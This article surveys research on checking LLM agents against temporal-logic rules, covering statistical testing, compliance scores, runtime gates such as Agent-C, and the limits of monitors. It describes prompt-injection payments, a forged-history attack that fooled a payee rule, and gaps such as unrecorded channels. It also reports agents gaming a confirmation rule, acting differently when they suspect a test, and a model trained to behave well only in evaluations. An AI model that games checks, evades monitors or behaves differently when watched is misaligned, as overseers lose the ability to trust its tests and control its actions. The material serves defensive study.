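*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees if the data determine when to stop, as happens when developers stop running tests as soon as the result looks clear.

A developer can show that the failure rate is below 5% with either 59 clean runs or 93 runs with at most one failure, provided they choose the number of runs in advance. If the developer instead plans 59 runs and, if exactly one fails, extends the test to 93, an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 5% has a 7.5% chance of passing overall, instead of at most 5%.

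Sequential tests allow early stopping. Bhardwaj uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible success rates, such as 90% and 80%. The test keeps a running total that starts at 0. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118 and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693. The agent passes if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. These limits are chosen for a 5% chance of failing an agent whose success rate is 90% and a 10% chance of passing one whose rate is 80%. An agent can therefore pass after 20 straight successes or fail after five straight failures.

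In the experiment, this test stopped after 22 runs on average, compared with 100 for the fixed-size test. But every run succeeded, which is the easiest case for stopping early. With true success rates of 90% or 80%, Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs. The paper also claims that comparing features of the traces, such as step structure and token counts, detected 86% of behavioural changes, while pass-or-fail tests detected none. The experiment introduced no deliberate regressions, so this figure doesn't show how often the method would catch a worse agent.

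A more flexible method uses an e-process, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies to audits of AI systems. It works like a series of bets against a hypothesis, here that the failure rate is at least 5%. The developer starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each clean run and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the developer can check after every run and stop at any time. Without any failures, reaching 20 takes 73 runs, compared with 59 in the fixed test. With one failure, it takes 112 clean runs in total, but the guarantee still holds.

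*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to stop testing once a confidence interval is narrow enough, which suits a developer who wants an estimate instead of a verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) offers a Bayesian alternative, but warns that the decision to stop may be invalid if the model changes during the test or if later tasks are chosen based on earlier results.

### Scoring partial compliance

Failure counts treat a run with one violation and a run with ten as equally bad. Elkoussy and Perez instead calculate a compliance score for each run. In AgentLTL, a procedure G is a set of constraints κᵢ, each with a positive weight wᵢ. If V is the set of constraints that the trace τ violates, the score is

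C(τ, G) = 1 − (total weight of V) / (total weight of G)

A run that satisfies every constraint scores 1, and one that violates all of them scores 0. The benchmark's constraints fall into six layers:

| Layer | What it checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The agent takes the required branch and avoids the forbidden one | 2.0 |
| L2 | Arguments match values given in the prompt | 1.5 |
| L3 | All calls occur in the required order | 4.0 |
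| L4 | Particular pairs of calls occur in the right order | 3.0 |
| L5 | Each tool has the required number of calls | 3.0 |
| L6 | All arguments match, including values calculated during the run | 1.0 |

L6 has a low weight because one early arithmetic error can make many later arguments wrong. L3, L4 and L5 together carry about 73% of the total weight.

The constraints for each task come from one gold trace, which a program produces by carrying out the procedure, so they can penalise valid alternatives. Suppose we take R1 as the gold trace for the refund agent and use one constraint for the order of the full call sequence, four for the order of neighbouring calls, and five requiring exactly one call to each tool. The total weight is 4 + 12 + 15 = 31. The scores below are calculated from the published formula, not measured in an experiment.

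| Run | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Correct | 1.00 |
| R2 | Correct | 0.77 |
| R3 | Correct | 0.90 |
| R4 | Correct: customer declines | 0.58 |
| R5 | Faulty: no identity check | 0.68 |
| R6 | Faulty: pays twice | 0.90 |
| R7 | Faulty: customer answered no | 1.00 |
| R8 | Faulty: never attempts the task | 0.10 |

As in graded matching, the double payment in R6 loses fewer points than the harmless swap in R2. R4 also scores lower than the run without an identity check. The formula doesn't require a gold trace. If the eight hand-written refund rules were used as constraints, R1 to R4 would all score 1. Even then, a serious violation could lower the score only slightly if the specification contains many other constraints, so developers should report results for the most important rules separately.

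### Compliance and correct answers

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, at five levels of difficulty. Each model made 360 runs without enforcement of the rules. The tools did simple integer calculations and had neutral names such as `tool_a`, so the models couldn't guess what to do from the names.

| Model | Order checks passed (L3) | Compliance | Correct answers |
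|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.622 | 0.909 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.686 | 0.874 | 0.433 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.450 | 0.831 | 0.828 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.292 | 0.789 | 0.508 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.153 | 0.735 | 0.944 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.111 | 0.617 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.119 | 0.596 | 0.556 |

A model can do well on correctness but worse on compliance, or the reverse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of its runs but scored only 0.735 for compliance. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 for compliance but gave the right answer in only 43.3% of its runs. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance over 360 runs, but how to interpret them depends on whether the required order matters.

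DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed about 95% of the checks on call counts and 96% of those on exact arguments, so it seems to have made mostly the right calls in a different order. Elkoussy and Perez observed models grouping calls that the procedure required one at a time. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent processes the items in a list and adds up the results, so their order doesn't affect the sum. If the order has no other purpose, points lost for changing it are little evidence of poor work. In a refund, however, the order matters, because asking for confirmation after the payment is useless.

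Which model scores higher can therefore depend on the weights. If we leave out the two layers about order and weight the other four equally, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 0.96 and Qwen3-Next-80B scores 0.92, which reverses their ranking. The logic doesn't supply the weights, so the developer has to choose them according to the harm each violation would cause.

### Training on the score

Because the score gives partial credit, it can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 examples of simplified procedures. The model produced 16 attempts for each prompt, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. Half the reward was the compliance score, a quarter was the correctness of the answer, and a quarter was closeness to the gold trace.

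On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775. The average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the original model often repeated calls without making progress. Correct answers rose from 3 to 18 out of 39 on kinds of procedure absent from training, and from 9 to 24 out of 39 with unfamiliar tool names. Accuracy stayed at 0% on one kind of procedure, which combined nested loops with branches.

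These results suggest that the model learned more than particular sequences of tool names. But the accuracy gain can't be attributed to the compliance score alone, since correct answers also earned a reward. The experiment tested only one small model with synthetic tools.

A specification used in the reward is no longer an independent test of the agent. Training favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour that exploits gaps in the rules. If a developer trains the refund agent on a rule that requires a call to `confirm` before every refund, the agent could earn full marks by always calling `confirm` and then paying regardless of the customer's answer, as in R7. A higher score on that rule wouldn't reveal the problem, but testing against the rule about refusals could, if the developer had kept that rule out of training.

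New tasks alone don't solve this, because the rules can have the same gap when applied to them. The developer also needs checks that weren't used in the reward, such as withheld rules, the shop's payment records and a person's review of some traces. The same problem arises when a developer keeps editing a prompt until the agent passes a fixed test suite. The suite can still detect later regressions, but to estimate how the agent will treat new customers, the developer needs tasks that they didn't use while editing.

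## Detecting and blocking violations in live use

Tests before release estimate how often an agent breaks a rule. In live use, a monitor can check each run as it happens and either report a violation or block the call that would cause it. Reporting is useful only if the rules catch real problems without too many false alarms. Blocking also requires a way to stop the call before it takes effect.

### What general rules detect

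Kekatos and colleagues measured detection by replaying recorded agent runs through a checker. For each of their five classes of risky action, they wrote a rule that requires an approval at some point before the action. The rule for payments, for example, is `G(pay → O approve)`. They applied the rules to GPT-4o's runs on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, and to the STAC attack chains.

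| Runs | Flagged by at least one rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |

The researchers' own program and MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal rules about data and time, flagged the same 347 chains in STAC. Two other monitors, VeriMon and DejaVu, gave the same result. This is good evidence that the program evaluated the formulas correctly, but little evidence that the rules and predicates are right, because all the monitors used the same labelled events. STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

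The false-alarm rate on AgentDojo is too high for automatic blocking. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 38%, and attacks are likely to be much rarer in live use than in a benchmark. If 10 of 1,000 runs contained a successful attack, then at the measured rates the rules would flag about 7 of them and about 290 of the 990 benign runs. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the rules only to select runs for a person to review.

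The false alarms occur mainly because AgentDojo has no recorded approvals. Without them, `G(pay → O approve)` reduces to `G ¬pay`, which bans every payment. The results then depend on how often attacks and ordinary tasks involve risky actions, which varies between AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
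| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, attackers and ordinary customers both ask the agent to move money, so the rules flag nearly everything. In travel, few actions fall into the five classes, so the rules miss most attacks. The overall detection rate of 70.1% therefore depends partly on the benchmark's mix of tasks. It also depends on the agent, ranging from 48.4% to 91.7% across 22 models.

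### What history adds

A rule can do better when the trace contains relevant history. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays an account that appears in the transaction history. In the attack, an email contains an instruction to pay an account that appears nowhere else. The last call looks normal in both runs, and only the earlier events show that the payee in the attack is new.

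The researchers wrote a rule that allows a transfer only if the payee has appeared before as a sender or recipient in the account's records:

`∀p: G(transfer(p) → O known(p))`

The table compares this rule with the general payment rule on GPT-4o's banking runs. Each row covers a single rule, so the figures aren't comparable with the banking figures for all five rules.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
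|---|---|---|
| No payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| No payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

Compared with the general rule, the payee rule removes almost half the false alarms but loses about an eighth of the detections. An alarm was 1.8 times as likely in a successful attack as in a benign run under the general rule, and 2.9 times as likely under the payee rule.

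Twenty-five benign runs are too few for a precise estimate, so the researchers also pooled 700 benign banking runs from many models. The payee rule removed the false alarm from 75 of them. It couldn't have added any, because every payment it flags also breaks the general rule when there are no approvals. Across 22 models, the false-alarm rate fell by a median of 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o.

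A similar rule for the workspace tasks flags emails to people who aren't in the user's directory. False alarms fell from seven to five in 46 benign runs (15.2% to 10.9%), and detection fell from 42.5% to 39.2%.

Neither rule can detect bad intentions. A company's legitimate first payment to a new supplier breaks the payee rule, and a fraudulent payment to an existing supplier satisfies it. Someone could also tamper with the recorded history, so the evidence that a payee is known must come from a trusted source.

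### Harm that the rules don't cover

The general rules did much worse on R-Judge. They flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of 270 safe ones (16.3%). In most of the unsafe records, the harm is in the content, such as a privacy leak, misinformation or dangerous advice. Two emails can come from identical sequences of calls even though only one reveals a customer's medical history.

Kekatos and colleagues interpret this result as a limit on what any check of tool calls can find. That seems too strong, because the low score also reflects the choice of rules. Their figures correspond to an F1 of about 34%, while the monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, which also uses predicates on tool calls, reached the 91.8% mentioned earlier.

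In one R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The five general rules don't flag this, but a more specific rule that requires consent before any permanent grant of access does. Content that no predicate captures still needs another check, such as a language model that reads each message before the agent sends it.

### Which violations a monitor can prevent

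To prevent a violation, a monitor has to detect it before the action takes effect. In the replay of AgentDojo, at least one rule flagged 52.4% of successful attacks before the final harmful call and another 17.7% only at that call. The rules never flagged the remaining 29.9%. A monitor that holds each call while checking it could have intervened in the first two groups.

These figures don't show how many attacks blocking would have stopped. Since the rules also flag legitimate actions, an early alarm may have nothing to do with the attack. An agent might also respond to a blocked call by trying to do the same thing another way, and replaying old runs can't show whether it would.

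A gate is a monitor that holds operations until it has checked them. Ferrando gives four conditions under which a gate prevents all unsafe effects. The examples here apply these conditions to the refund agent.

1. Every effect passes through the gate. This fails if the agent can also reach the payment service through a command line that the gate doesn't cover.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the gate compares each request with what has actually happened. Otherwise, an agent could send two refund requests at once and get both through, because neither payment has happened when the gate checks the other.
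3. The gate rejects every unsafe request, and the operation waits for its answer. This fails if a predicate misses payments, as the keyword list in the earlier example did.
4. Whenever the gate rejects a request or stops working, the operation doesn't go ahead. This fails if the software lets calls through when the monitor times out.

The proof is by induction on the number of completed effects. Let L be the set of allowed sequences of effects. L contains the empty sequence ε and every prefix of each of its sequences. Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far.

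- At the start, u = ε, which is in L.
- Suppose u is in L and the agent requests an effect x. If the gate blocks x, u doesn't change, so it is still in L.
- If the gate releases x, the new sequence is ux. The gate rejects every x for which ux is outside L, so ux must be in L.

The sequence of completed effects therefore always stays in L. In R6, u already contains one refund when the agent requests another. The rule against paying twice excludes ux from L, so the gate blocks the second refund.

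Liveness properties such as `F email` can't define L, because they don't hold for every beginning of an allowed sequence. A gate can stop an agent from sending an email, but it can't make the agent send one. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the agent will be useful, because a gate that blocks everything keeps u empty and so satisfies all four conditions.

The requirement to block when the monitor fails, known as failing closed, means that if the monitor crashes, the shop can't pay any refunds until someone repairs it. Failing open keeps the service running, but violations may then go unblocked. A developer could choose separately for each operation, for instance failing closed for refunds and open for order lookups, which only read data.

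### Checking calls as the model writes them

Kamath and colleagues built a system called Agent-C that checks a tool call before the agent can execute it:

1. The model writes a tool name and arguments.
2. Agent-C fetches any shop data that the rules mention, such as the owner of an order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and uses Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to determine whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy all the rules.
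4. If such a continuation exists, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.
5. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation, which the model receives at its next step.

If Z3 can't find an answer in time, Agent-C also discards the call. With open-weight models, Agent-C can delete just the rejected part of the output and regenerate it. Providers of closed models don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt to those models.

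The researchers tested Agent-C on the 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. They also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the policy, and utility is the share that also complete the task. All five models they tested had 100% conformance with Agent-C. The table gives results for three of the models on the ordinary tasks.

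| Model | Domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

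Utility rose in every row, so the checks achieved conformance without stopping the agents from working. The gains were large for Qwen3-32B but small for the stronger models. Claude's gain on the airline tasks was less than one task in 50.

Agent-C also had higher conformance than two other guardrails. On the shop tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules, reached 84.1%. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge calls against the written policy, reached 77.1%. AgentSpec had slightly higher utility on the airline tasks, at 38.7%.

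The adversarial tasks show why instructions in the prompt aren't enough. In one, a customer who paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Without Agent-C, Claude tried to make the refund even though the policy in its prompt forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

### What 100% conformance means

The 100% conformance result is largely a consequence of Agent-C's design, which lets a call through only if the trace can still satisfy the rules. A lower score would point to a fault in the software or a difference between the rules and the test. The reported harm rate of 0% adds no separate evidence. The researchers count a run as harmful only if it breaks the policy and completes the attack, so full conformance guarantees zero harm.

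An agent can also conform without completing its task. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B conformed in every shop run but completed only 53.3% of the tasks.

An unfinished run conforms as long as the agent can still satisfy the rules, even if the verdict is undecided. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C checks whether the rules allow the trace to end there. If a required call is missing, Agent-C can end the run with an error. The proof of compliance covers only runs that end without this error.

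The rules also have to reflect the policy and use reliable evidence. As noted earlier, one of the shop's rules accepts any payment identifier that contains `gift_card`. For policies that require the customer's consent, the researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the approval in the trace. If the agent makes that call itself, the trace shows only that the agent reported an approval. A separate program that reads the customer's reply would provide better evidence that the customer agreed.

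Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the shop's data. If an employee cancels an order between the check and the call, the agent may act on outdated information. This is the same problem as two simultaneous refund requests, except that one of the changes comes from outside the agent.

The checks also take time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without restrictions. Memory use rose by only about 2 GB, to 70 GB. Re-prompting uses more tokens than regenerating part of the output. In a comparison of the two methods with Qwen3-8B on the shop tasks, re-prompting raised the average input per call to the agent from 4,156 to 5,437 tokens, and the average output from 359 to 600. It also lowered utility from 42.1% to 36.5%.

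### Warnings and forced stops

Elkoussy and Perez tested what happens when a monitor blocks calls and then either lets the agent continue or ends the run. They used the synthetic arithmetic tasks on which they had measured compliance without enforcement, and added two settings:

- Block-and-warn blocks a call that breaks a rule and tells the model why. If the model immediately repeats exactly the same call, the monitor lets it through.
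- Soft-block also blocks the call and returns an error, but it ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

Compliance is the weighted score described in the previous section, and accuracy is the share of correct final answers.

| Model | Compliance: no enforcement | Compliance: block-and-warn | Compliance: soft-block | Accuracy: no enforcement | Accuracy: block-and-warn | Accuracy: soft-block |
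|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
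| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance in five of the seven models. The paper reports that average accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points, but only because accuracy rose sharply for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It fell for the other five models.

Enforcement can interfere with an agent that was already getting the right answers, as it did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With block-and-warn, the model passed 66% of the checks on the full order of calls, up from 15%. But it passed fewer of the checks on whether it took the correct branch (82%, down from 95%), and its accuracy fell by 23 points. Perhaps the rules required one order even where another would have worked, so the warnings interrupted sound plans. The experiment doesn't test this, and Elkoussy and Perez say they can't yet explain when enforcement helps and when it hurts.

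According to the paper's text, soft-block was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but in its figures it was worst for three models on compliance and five on accuracy. On either measure, ending the run often did more damage than letting the agent try again. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy, for example, rose to 91.1% when it could keep correcting itself but stayed near 50% under soft-block.

Block-and-warn is still unsuitable as a strict gate because it lets a blocked call through if the model immediately repeats it. The models did this in only about 2% of cases, but if the call is a refund without an identity check, each of those cases is an unsafe payment. A refund agent needs a version that gives the same warning but keeps blocking the call until the customer passes the check.

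### Stopping midway

The arithmetic tools in this experiment change nothing outside the run, so the worst a forced stop can cause is a wrong answer. Elkoussy and Perez point out that in other systems, stopping partway through a transaction can itself cause harm.

Suppose an airline agent moves a customer to another flight by cancelling the old booking and then making a new one. If a monitor ends the run between these steps to keep the agent from breaking a rule, the customer has no flight and is worse off than if the agent had never started.

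Developers can reduce this risk by requiring the new booking before the cancellation, as in the rule `G(cancel → O book)`. An interruption then leaves the customer with two flights instead of none. The monitor should also check everything it can, such as whether the customer's fare allows changes, before the first step that is hard to reverse. Developers could also replace the two tools with one that makes both changes or neither.

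If none of this is possible, the software needs a way to repair an interrupted transaction, such as restoring the old booking. This can fail if someone else has taken the seat. Automatic repairs should also pass through the gate, because they can break rules just as the agent's actions can.

Blocking one call can also prevent the agent from fulfilling a duty. If the monitor blocks the closing email because it contains another customer's address, the agent has paid the refund but hasn't told the customer. If the run ended there, the agent would never tell them. It is better to block the email, tell the agent why and let it write another.

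### Choosing a response

The right response to a violation depends on how much harm the action could do, whether anyone can reverse it, and how often the rule raises a false alarm. The table lists suggested responses for the refund agent.

| Situation | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without an identity check | Block the call and tell the agent what is missing | The agent can still check the customer's identity |
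| Second refund after the first succeeded | Block the call | The customer already has the money |
| Second refund after the first timed out | Hold the call and ask a person | The trace doesn't show whether the first payment went through |
| Agent tries to finish without sending an email | Remind the agent before the run ends | Blocking a call can't produce the email |
| Fifth lookup of the same order | Log it | Reading the order again does no harm |

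Logging is also a good way to start with a new rule. The developer can run the rule on live traffic without blocking anything, read the runs it flags and count the false alarms. If the rule proves reliable, the developer can then switch it to blocking. But if the action it covers could do serious and irreversible harm, it is safer to require a person's approval from the start than to wait for evidence from the logs.

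Warning the agent without blocking its action suits advice that the agent may have good reason to ignore, such as a preference for one search tool over another. It offers little protection against an attack that plants instructions, because those instructions may also lead the agent to ignore the warning.

Asking a person makes sense when the monitor can't determine whether an action is legitimate, as with a payment to a new supplier. The request should show the payee, the amount and the reason for the alarm. Any approval should cover only that payment.

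People can handle only a limited number of approval requests, however. If the payee rule flagged 24% of benign banking runs, as it did for GPT-4o, 1,000 such runs would produce 240 requests. Reviewers who see mostly harmless payments may start approving them without reading the details. A bank could reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for payments to new payees above a certain amount, but small fraudulent payments would then go through without review.

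## What a satisfied specification does and does not establish

A passing run shows only that its recorded events, as classified by the predicates, satisfy the rules being checked. Developers usually want to conclude more, and each further conclusion needs another premise.

| Conclusion | Further premise | How the premise can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actual events, classified in this way, satisfy the rules | The record is complete and genuine | The agent pays through a command line that no hook covers |
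| The agent followed the rules | The predicates are correct | A keyword list counts `invite_user_to_slack` as an approval |
| The run was acceptable | The rules capture what the shop wants | No rule requires a refund after the customer says yes |
| The agent will behave acceptably with other customers | Future runs resemble the tested ones | Every scripted customer in the tests agreed to the refund |

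Each conclusion also depends on the premises in the rows above it. The conclusion drawn from a failed check depends on the first two premises. If the recorder loses a refund, `G(refund → O verify)` can hold on the recorded trace even though the agent broke the rule. If it loses an identity check, the same rule raises a false alarm.

A monitor can reach the wrong verdict even when the record contains every event. Kekatos and colleagues tested this on their rule that the agent may send money only to payees who appear in the account's records. They took 403 banking attacks that the rule had flagged and added one line to each, naming the attacker's account in the format of a genuine entry. The rule then accepted 94% of them, although the agent's actions were the same as before. The researchers then changed the predicate so that a payee counted as known only if the name appeared in the reply to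 a lookup the agent had made. This defeated every version of the attack they tried, with no loss of detection and no extra false alarms. It would not help against an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup.

### What the customer's answer adds

In R7, the agent pays after the customer refuses. The tool names are the same as in R1, so any rule that checks only tool names must give both runs the same verdict, however expressive its logic.

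Recording the customer's answer removes the problem, because rule 6, `G(declined → (¬refund W accepted))`, can then reject R7. A pass now means that no refund followed a recorded refusal unless the record shows a later acceptance. The following runs would still pass:

- The customer writes "Fine, forget it", and the program that labels replies counts this as a yes.
- The customer agrees to a refund for order 8841, and the agent refunds order 8814.
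- The agent offers $40, the customer agrees, and the agent pays $25.
- The agent falsely claims that the offer expires in one minute, and the customer agrees.

The first run passes because of a faulty predicate. To catch the second and third, the developer can record the order and amount with each answer and require the refund to match them. Kekatos and colleagues likewise propose tying each payment approval to an exact payee and amount, but they couldn't test this because the benchmarks don't record approvals in that form. Catching the fourth requires a check on the agent's message. Each addition exposes another fault, but only one the developer has thought of.

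### Faults of order, content, judgement and motive

Temporal rules handle faults of order well, such as skipping the identity check, as in R5. The false deadline is a fault of content, because the agent was allowed to write to the customer at that point but wrote something untrue. Sheffler acknowledges in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* that temporal expressions can't address errors that can be found only by analysing the meaning of text, images or the conversation. Such faults are common in R-Judge, where the general rules flagged fewer than a quarter of the unsafe records.

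A rule can still catch some faults of content by comparing the agent's words with the rest of the trace. Elkoussy and Perez do this for an agent that answers questions about a code repository. Let a be the final answer, ent(a) the file paths, identifiers and numbers in it, and out(τ) those that appear in the tool results of trace τ. The rule is:

∀e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ)

In the paper's example, two runs give the same correct answer, but in one of them the agent never opened a file and answered from what the model had memorised. The rule rejects that run. Satisfying the rule establishes that the names in the answer came up in the search, but the answer can still be wrong. If the agent read about two functions and confused them, its answer would pass.

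Faults of judgement are harder to turn into rules. Suppose the shop lets the agent grant a refund when a delivery was "unreasonably late", and the agent grants one for a parcel that came a day late. The steps are in order and the email is accurate, but the decision is poor. The shop could require a delay of at least five days, but that would remove the agent's discretion. If the shop wants the agent to keep it, someone has to review how the agent uses it.

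The trace doesn't record motive. One agent may produce R1 because it follows the shop's policy, and another because it expects someone to be watching. The customer gets the same service from both, but the difference matters for predicting what each agent will do when it believes nobody is watching. Motive is therefore relevant to the fourth premise in the table but not to the verdict for the run.

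### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements can't be checked on a single run, even if the trace is complete. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In a second run, with the same free and busy times, the meeting is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable by itself, but comparing the two runs shows that the secret reason influenced the offer.

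For a run t, let in(t) be the request, free(t) the free and busy times, and out(t) the offer. The requirement is:

∀t, t′: in(t) = in(t′) ∧ free(t) = free(t′) → out(t) = out(t′)

Requirements of this kind are called hyperproperties, a term Clarkson and Schneider coined in 2008, according to *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025). Each trace satisfies or violates an ordinary temporal rule on its own. A hyperproperty applies to a set of traces, which can violate it even if each trace would be acceptable alone.

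Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation of this requirement. A run compared with itself has matching inputs and matching offers, so every run on its own satisfies the requirement. A monitor without false alarms therefore can't flag any run. The result follows almost directly from the definition, but it covers every single-run monitor, including one that uses a language model.

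An experiment with nine language models as monitors matched the proof. When the models judged the assistant's actions one at a time, eight never blocked the leaking runs, and the ninth blocked 3 of 30, about as often as it blocked harmless runs. When the same models were given both runs side by side, eight identified the leak in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick identified it in 17.

A developer who needs such a requirement can accept false alarms, for example by blocking every offer once the assistant has read the private reasons. Alternatively, the developer can run the agent on pairs of inputs that differ only in the secret and compare the results. The researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak in 80 episodes. Their first analysis had reported one because the program counted a difference in wording, although the offered slots were identical. The comparison therefore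 needs a correct definition of "output", just as a rule needs correct predicates. The developer can also prevent the leak by giving the assistant only the free and busy times.

The strict requirement is sometimes too strong. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) points out that even a password checker violates it, because its reply reveals whether a guess was right. For such a program, a better requirement limits how much information the output reveals.

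### Statements about probability

Agents that choose at random also need a different requirement. If the assistant picks between slots 10 and 11 by chance, two runs with identical inputs can differ even though nothing has leaked. The requirement should be that the probability of each offer doesn't depend on the secret. One run can't show whether an assistant meets this requirement, because an assistant that chooses by chance and one that chooses by the secret could both offer slot 11.

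The same applies to simpler statements, such as "the agent skips the identity check in fewer than 1% of runs". A single run that includes the check is compatible with any skip rate below 100%. The developer needs either a sample of the size worked out for repeated tests or a model that supplies the probabilities. If a model gives a 2% chance that the agent skips the check and a 50% chance that it then pays, the chance of an unchecked refund is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%. The accuracy of this result depends on the accuracy of those two probabilities.

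Those numbers usually come from a sample too. *ProbGuard* (2025) records an agent's runs, reduces each event to the predicates that matter for the rule, and counts how often one state follows another. It aims to collect enough runs for the estimated probabilities to be within a chosen error of the true ones, with a chosen confidence. This guarantee assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. An angry message early in a conversation might affect what the agent does ten steps later, but the model won't capture that effect if the states don't record the message.

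### From the test to live use

Customers and tools in live use differ from those in a test, and a good test suite can reduce that difference. An agent that recognises the test is harder to deal with. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

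These scores measure what models can do when asked. They don't measure how often a model suspects an evaluation during a task, or whether it then acts differently. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, gives some evidence on both questions. In hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, the models seemed to suspect an evaluation in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes in which they controlled the robot step by step. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the episodes with apparent suspicion were unsafe, compared with 39% of those without it. The difference was in the same direction for two other open-weight models.

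This comparison doesn't prove that suspicion made the models safer, since the more obviously dangerous tasks may have prompted both suspicion and caution. Suspicion can also lead to unsafe behaviour. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it despite the hazard.

Experiments that change a model's beliefs directly are better evidence of cause. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several. In one, altering models' internal signals of being tested changed their safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, inserting or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often a model acted covertly. The paper also describes a model that researchers trained to add type annotations to its Python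 code during evaluations but not in deployment. If a rule required those annotations, this model would satisfy it in every test and break it in deployment, however many tests the developer ran.

None of this shows that ordinary agents skip routine steps, such as identity checks, when they think nobody is testing them. A developer can check whether they do by applying the same rules to live traces and comparing the violation rates with those from tests. The verdict on a live run is valid whether or not the run resembles a test, so an agent's ability to recognise tests doesn't weaken it.

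Live monitoring covers only the operations that the recording software can observe, and Ferrando limits his guarantees to those operations. If agents coordinate through channels that the software doesn't record, their traces can satisfy every rule without showing that coordination.

### The case for a narrow check

The case for using these checks is still strong despite these limits, because in many jobs following the procedure is part of doing the work correctly. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a medical agent that must check whether a treatment is unsafe for a patient. If the agent skips that check, it has done the job wrongly even if it happens to recommend the right treatment. Whether the check took place is a question about events, so we can test it with a temporal rule, without any theory of what the agent intended.

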